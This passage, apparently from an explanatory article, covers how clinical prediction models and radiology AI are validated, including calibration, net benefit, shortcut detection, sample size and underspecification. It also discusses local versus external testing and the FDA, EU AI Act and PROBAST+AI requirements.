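| 500 patients at 40% | 200 | 175 | 125 |
| All patients | 250 | 250 | 151 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 is ideal | 0 | −0.7 |
| Calibration slope | 1 is ideal | 0.62 | 1.0 |

At hospital 1, the predicted total is exactly right, but the individual predictions are too extreme. At hospital 2, the spread is right, but every patient's odds are about half what the model predicts. Developers can repair the model for hospital 2 by adding −0.7 to its constant, but for hospital 1 they also have to shrink the weights.

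Some researchers estimate a and b together, which gives a different intercept. For hospital 1 it would be −0.37, even though the total is right, because a then describes the error for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%. Nishino and colleagues report intercepts of −0.37 to −0.22 for left-out hospitals and conclude that their models overestimate risk overall, but their figures make more sense if they estimated a and b together. In a separate analysis of complications other than infection, which affected 3% of patients, the intercept was −1.44 and the slope 0.60. With b fixed at 1, that intercept would mean that the model overstated the odds fourfold, which is hard to believe because the three hospitals had similar complication rates. Used together, the intercept and slope turn a predicted 3% into an actual 2.9%. If a and b were estimated together, the logistic regression's predictions for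 all complications were accurate for patients given a 10% risk but too high for those given 50%, whose actual risk was about 44%.

An apparent error in calibration can also come from how the new hospital records the outcome. Benovic and colleagues' patients had repeated checks for delirium in the week after surgery. A hospital that checks only once will miss cases, so the model will seem to overestimate the risk there. Image labels vary too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52.

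### Does the model help with the decision, and for whom?

The delirium model flags patients with a predicted risk above about 26%. On the random fifth of patients, its sensitivity was 68% and its specificity 76%. If 238 of 1,000 patients develop delirium, the same rate as in the study, the model would flag 162 of them and raise 183 false alarms.

Researchers can combine these two numbers into the net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

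net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

where t is the cut-off. A doctor who acts at a 26% risk accepts about three unnecessary treatments for each case she catches, so each false alarm costs 0.34 of a true one. The net benefit is about 99 per 1,000 patients, as good as finding 99 cases without any false alarms. Treating everyone would give −23. In a hospital where only 14% of patients develop delirium, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a net benefit of just 24. A test at a new hospital should therefore report results at the cut-off that doctors there would use. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs. At the left-out Japanese hospitals, it was above zero from 1% to 30%.

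Results by subgroup can reveal failures that don't show in the overall result, if each subgroup has enough cases. Benovic and colleagues found no significant bias by sex or native language, but their random test set included only 38 patients with delirium. With so few cases, even a large difference in performance between men and women could easily fail to reach significance.

To detect a shortcut, researchers can also compare patients who are alike except for the disease. Van Calster and colleagues report such a test of Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture network. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random test set. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Researchers can also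 match patients at a new hospital, which may expose a shortcut that works there too.

### How many patients and how many hospitals?

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, usually the patients who had the event. With 38 delirium cases, the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity ran from 52% to 82%. With 100 cases, an estimate of 68% would have an interval of about 59% to 77%, and with 200 cases, the interval would be about 62% to 74%.

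Estimating a calibration slope precisely takes more than 100 events. The Japanese logistic regression had 3,884 events and a slope of 0.90, with an interval of 0.87 to 0.93. With 100 similar events, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.1, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the predictions were too extreme. Even 100 events are hard to collect for rare outcomes. If 0.3% of patients suffer nerve damage after a joint replacement, 100 cases require about 33,000 operations.

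Ten thousand patients from one new hospital give a precise answer about that hospital but not about the next one. To estimate how much performance varies, researchers need many hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model for deaths from covid-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. They give the average result and a 95% prediction interval, which is the range to expect in a new group:

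| | Average | Range expected in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Deaths per 100 predicted | 65 | 23–189 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |

On average the model predicted too many deaths, but at some hospitals it predicted too few. If one of those hospitals lowered every predicted risk to correct for the average error, its predictions could get worse.

Pooling hid a similar difference in Japan. For all three left-out hospitals together, the logistic regression's slope and intercept imply that a patient given a 30% risk had an actual risk of about 27%. At the smallest hospital, the slope was 1.24 and the intercept 0.58, which imply an actual risk of about 39% for the same prediction. A doctor there who relied on the pooled result would think the model slightly overestimated risk, when it substantially underestimated the risk of her high-risk patients.

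### Choosing a model by its internal score

Developers usually have several candidate models and keep the one that scores best on held-out patients from the training hospital. If several models tie, the score can't be used to choose between them, even though they may perform very differently at other hospitals. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, because the training data and the internal test don't determine which of many equally high-scoring models the developers will end up with.

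The creatinine and urea formulas from the section on simple models are an example. They would still score the same on more patients from the training hospital if the two tests always rise and fall together there. In neural networks, the random starting point can determine which of several models with the same internal score training produces. Developers who retrain a network therefore can't assume that an old external test applies to the new version, even if the internal score is the same. They could train it ten times and test all ten versions at the new hospital. If they then keep the version that did best, they need another hospital for the final test.

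What if the models don't tie? Earlier research found that models that do better on data from the training source generally do better on new data too, which would make the internal score a safe guide. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this pattern can hide large groups of patients for whom the opposite is true. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

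1. Train many different models on the same data. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 on four public collections to tell normal images from abnormal ones.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from those four collections.
3. Apply every model to a new collection, here 71,433 images from MIMIC, and record which images it classifies correctly.
4. Choose a number of images, such as 55,000. Search for the set of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with the accuracy from step 2. The search gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps.
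5. Check the correlation with models that took no part in the search.

The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 on all the MIMIC images but −0.60 on the selected 55,000, which make up 77% of the collection. For cancer slides from two new hospitals, the researchers found negative correlations in sets containing about 25% and 40% of the images.

In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model could be the "worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support a weaker claim, that better models tended to do worse on these images. They don't show that the best model came last, or how much worse the better models did. Suppose one model correctly classifies 68% of the selected images and 90% of the others, while a second correctly classifies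 70% and 60%. The first is only 2 points worse on the selected images, which make up 77% of the total, and is about 5 points better overall.

Selecting the images afterwards also exaggerates the effect, because the search selects images that better models get wrong, and any large collection will contain some. But Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the final check, so the result isn't specific to the models used in the search. It was weaker but persisted when the two sets of models had entirely different designs. Random sets of images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

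But the final check used the same images as the search. A more convincing test would be to describe the selected patients, find new patients who fit the description, and see whether the better models do worse on them too. The researchers began to describe the selected patients, and found that a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full collection. That difference is too small to identify the affected patients in advance.

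Wrong labels could also account for part of the effect. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a good model's prediction will usually differ from it, while a poor model's will sometimes match it by luck. This is unlikely to explain most of 55,000 images, though. The study is good evidence that a model can have a high average and still do worse for many patients, but the 75% figure came from searching for the largest such group, so it doesn't estimate how many patients a typical model fails.

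### Should every hospital run its own test?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever fully validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They want developers to test promising models at many hospitals, and each hospital to test a model locally before adopting it. They also question journals that demand an external validation with every new model, since developers may report only a site where the model did well.

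Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *All models are local* (2023) and propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation. A hospital would test the model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it to the data from the silent period, and repeat the test regularly while the model is in use. They point out that researchers often choose whatever external datasets are available, rather than ones that resemble the patients the model is for. They also think a model whose inputs reflect how a hospital works perhaps shouldn't transfer. If a model that predicts readmission did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. A shorter version in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that doctors at different hospitals may respond differently to the same prediction,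 so only a local test can establish whether the model is useful.

Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital should do its own testing even if a model has done well on similar patients elsewhere. Nobody has a validated way to measure similarity between populations, they write, and hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

The case for repeating the test is strong. Van Calster and colleagues cite the results of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. The AUC did not steadily decline, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

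But local tests take time and staff at every site, and a small hospital may not have enough patients. The smallest Japanese hospital recorded 578 patients with complications in 51 months, so a silent trial there would need about nine months to collect 100. Collecting 100 patients with complications other than infection would take more than three years, by which time the model might be out of date. External validation takes less work per hospital, because hundreds of hospitals can learn from one good study that a model is bad. But researchers have to obtain comparable data from many places, and the result may still not hold at a hospital outside the study.

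Local validation also can't reveal a shortcut that works at the test hospital, and adjusting a model to local data can introduce a new one. Testing at a hospital with different practices might expose either.

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, repeated tests become harder to interpret. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and extra care prompted by its warnings saves 20 of the 40 who would have died. The recorded death rate is now 20%, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates it to 20%, similar patients may no longer get the extra care, and their death rate would then return to 40%.

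Other researchers take positions between the two. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends external validation, but with new data from the population the model is meant for. *From bedside to bench*, from June 2026, considers external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the hospital where it was developed, and says researchers must repeat it as care changes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, from September 2026, would choose the test according to the model's intended use. A hospital that builds a model only for itself could test it on later patients and then run a silent trial, while tests at other hospitals become particularly important if those hospitals will use the model.

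This division of labour is sensible, but a model used only at the hospital where it was developed can still harm patients by relying on a shortcut, as the chest drain network could.

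## Which checks are required before clinical use, and are they made?

A company that sells a model only has to run the tests the law requires, not every test researchers recommend. In the United States, most AI software for reading X-rays and scans goes through a review called 510(k), in which the company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025.

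### What US law requires

The binding rules, called special controls, differ by type of device. Those for software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous date from 2020 and appear in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The manufacturer must show that the software improves doctors' readings, and must test it on enough cases from important patient groups to measure performance in each. Examples include groups defined by confounders, other diseases and how staff took the image.

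In June 2026 the FDA added controls for software that measures structures in images and follows an agreed plan for updates. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* repeats the requirement about groups and also requires the test data to be independent of the training data. Neither regulation requires patients from a different hospital or a minimum number of cases.

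Requiring manufacturers to test groups separately can expose a shortcut without data from a second hospital. The portable-scanner rule from the first section has an AUC of 0.85 in hospital A, but only 0.50 within each scanner group, because it flags every patient scanned on the portable machine and nobody scanned on the fixed one. The manufacturer would discover this only by testing the two groups separately.

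Some models don't go through FDA review, because software that supports doctors' decisions doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. Two of these are that it doesn't analyse medical images and that a doctor can understand the basis of its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA dropped a discussion of how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, both of which could previously count against a product. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the changes will probably let more AI software reach doctors without review.

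The condition about understanding gives little protection against spurious correlations, as the readable but misleading asthma weight in the pneumonia model showed.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's advice on testing is much more detailed than the regulations. But FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is still a draft, marked "not for implementation", and its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version. For test data and results, FDA recommends that manufacturers:

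- take test data, in general, from different sites than the training data
- avoid relying on a single site (at least three geographically diverse US hospitals or health systems "may be appropriate")
- report performance by patient characteristics, by site and by equipment, with confidence intervals
- keep the test data away from the developers, and fix the analysis plan before the study starts
- state in the labelling where the training and test data came from and how many patients they cover

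The draft also describes shortcuts, which a model can learn if the images of all the patients with the disease came from one machine, or if the photographs of melanomas include a ruler. The FDA warns that the spurious correlation may be particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same confounder as the training data.

It also warns about software that rejects poor images before making a diagnosis, since some rejected images may be difficult cases. Suppose a phone app for skin disease correctly identifies 72 of 80 easy cases and 6 of 20 hard ones, a sensitivity of 78%. If a quality filter rejects the 20 hard cases, the reported sensitivity rises to 90%, although no patient is better off. The FDA therefore suggests also calculating a worst case in which the model gets every rejected image wrong, which here gives 72%.

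The final guidance may come soon. FDA put it on the second-tier list of planned guidance for fiscal year 2026, but has now made it a top priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The FDA has already finalized its guidance on updating models. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. Such a plan should arguably include a new external test after each retraining because of underspecification.

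For generative AI, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper (August 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no current requirements.

### What European law requires

The EU's medical device regulations require manufacturers to show, with clinical evidence, that a product is safe and performs as intended, but they don't specify how many hospitals must take part in testing an AI model.

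The AI Act is more specific about data. Article 10 requires the training and test data for "high-risk" systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health, and take account of the setting where the system will be used. A model trained at one teaching hospital and sold to family doctors would be hard to defend under the last requirement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Neither article sets a minimum number of patients or hospitals.

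These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. A product already on sale by that date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so some older models could stay in use without ever meeting the requirements.

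Lawyers had disagreed about whether the high-risk rules would cover medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the political agreement of May 2026 settled the question. But Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 that could remove medical devices from those rules.

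### How reviewers judge a published model

Two further documents apply to research papers, and neither has legal force. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline from 2024, says that authors should explain how they decided on the sample size, how they built the model and tested it internally, and how any evaluation data differ from the development data. Authors can comply fully even if their sample was too small and nobody has tested the model elsewhere, as long as they report this.

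PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of a prediction model study. It has 34 questions, 16 about developing the model and 18 about evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. The questions cover participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting as the topics of the analysis questions. Reviewers rate each area as low risk, high risk or unclear. A single high rating makes the overall rating high, according to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*.

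Here is how a reviewer might apply the tool to the delirium model of Benovic and colleagues, which the previous section described:

- **Participants:** The patients came from five centres and were much like those the model is for, which suggests a low risk of bias.
- **Predictors:** The rating should be high if doctors want a warning before surgery, because the model needs the actual length of the operation. If they use it afterwards, there is no problem.
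- **Outcome:** The repeated checks for delirium probably missed few cases.
- **Analysis:** This area needs some arithmetic.

The model has 15 inputs, and the researchers trained it on about 700 patients. The sample size formula from the section on overfitting gives a minimum of about 1,270 patients if the inputs explain 15% of the variation in outcome, and about 600 if they explain 30%. Any candidate inputs that the researchers tried and dropped would raise both minimums. However, the internal test showed little sign of overfitting.

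The random test set had too few cases, so the reviewer would give more weight to the test that left out one centre at a time, which used all 209 cases. The reviewer would still need to check that the researchers chose the inputs again in each round.

Two sensible reviewers could therefore give this model different overall ratings. The rating depends largely on when doctors are supposed to use the model, which is unrelated to overfitting or shortcuts.

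### How often do developers make these checks?

The count of 255 cleared devices doesn't show how many were tested at several hospitals. In the two reviews of published research discussed earlier, Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in 25% of 705 imaging studies, and Shi and colleagues found external tests in 30% of 47 studies of kidney injury. Both reviews cover research models, most of which will never reach patients, so the share of externally tested products on sale could be quite different.

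Ratings of bias are also discouraging, though the sample is tiny. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applied PROBAST+AI to machine learning studies, with ChatGPT making preliminary judgements and human reviewers the final ones. Of seven studies it rated, five appear to have a high risk of bias and two an unclear risk. All five had problems with their participants or data sources, and four also had problems with the analysis. Models that use social media posts may well have a higher risk of bias than models built on hospital records.

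A poor rating can also reflect poor reporting. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many of the studies it reviewed didn't report how they prevented leakage or tuned their models. The reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to reflect mostly missing information rather than demonstrable bias. If more authors followed TRIPOD+AI, reviewers would find it easier to tell whether a model was badly made or just badly reported.

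### Which shortcuts would pass?

A shortcut that works at every test hospital could pass all of these checks. For example, a network might detect only chest drains and report a collapsed lung whenever it finds one. It would miss every untreated case. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and 2% of other patients do, the network's AUC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.89. If three hospitals use drains in the same way, it will score 0.89 at all three, and its results may look just as good for men and women and for each type of scanner.

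The US rules on confounders would reveal this network's reliance on chest drains only if the manufacturer or a reviewer thought to separate patients with drains from those without. Someone who has read about the problem would probably do so, but the next such shortcut may not be well known yet. PROBAST+AI might miss the problem too, because even a large, carefully run study can produce a model that relies on drains.

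The asthma rule for pneumonia could pass too. So could networks that detect one tumour marker in place of another, as long as the two markers occur together at each test hospital.

The FDA reasonably prefers testing in US hospitals, because foreign patients and medical practice may differ from those the device is for. But this preference may make some shortcuts harder to find. A foreign hospital with different routines could expose a shortcut better than three American hospitals that all work the same way. A manufacturer could add one as an extra test without using its results to estimate performance in American patients.

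### Do stricter requirements delay useful tools?

Companies argue that the existing requirements are too heavy. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions (*Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification*, 2025). The radiology company Harrison.ai, which was behind the petition, called the US process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI" (Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket*). Eligible manufacturers would still have had to meet the design and labelling requirements, and would have monitored their products after release.

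The FDA denied an exemption request for radiology AI devices in April 2026. It cited variation in performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The evidence on transfer supports the concern about variation, and the difficulty of testing a model once doctors act on its warnings supports the concern about monitoring.

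European manufacturers object mainly to duplication. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry wanted to meet the AI Act's requirements through the existing device regulations instead of under two laws. The complaint is reasonable, and a single procedure could keep the same standards for data and testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

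All three groups have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the harm they describe is real. If a model could detect cancers that doctors miss, every month of extra testing would mean more missed cancers. At least 255 radiology devices were cleared in a year, so review doesn't stop companies from selling AI, though the figure leaves out any products that companies abandoned because of the cost of review.

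Testing is most burdensome for rare diseases because it takes a very large sample to find enough cases. A manufacturer can save time by picking known cases from the archives and adding a smaller number of healthy patients. That is enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but not the share of alarms that would be false at each hospital.
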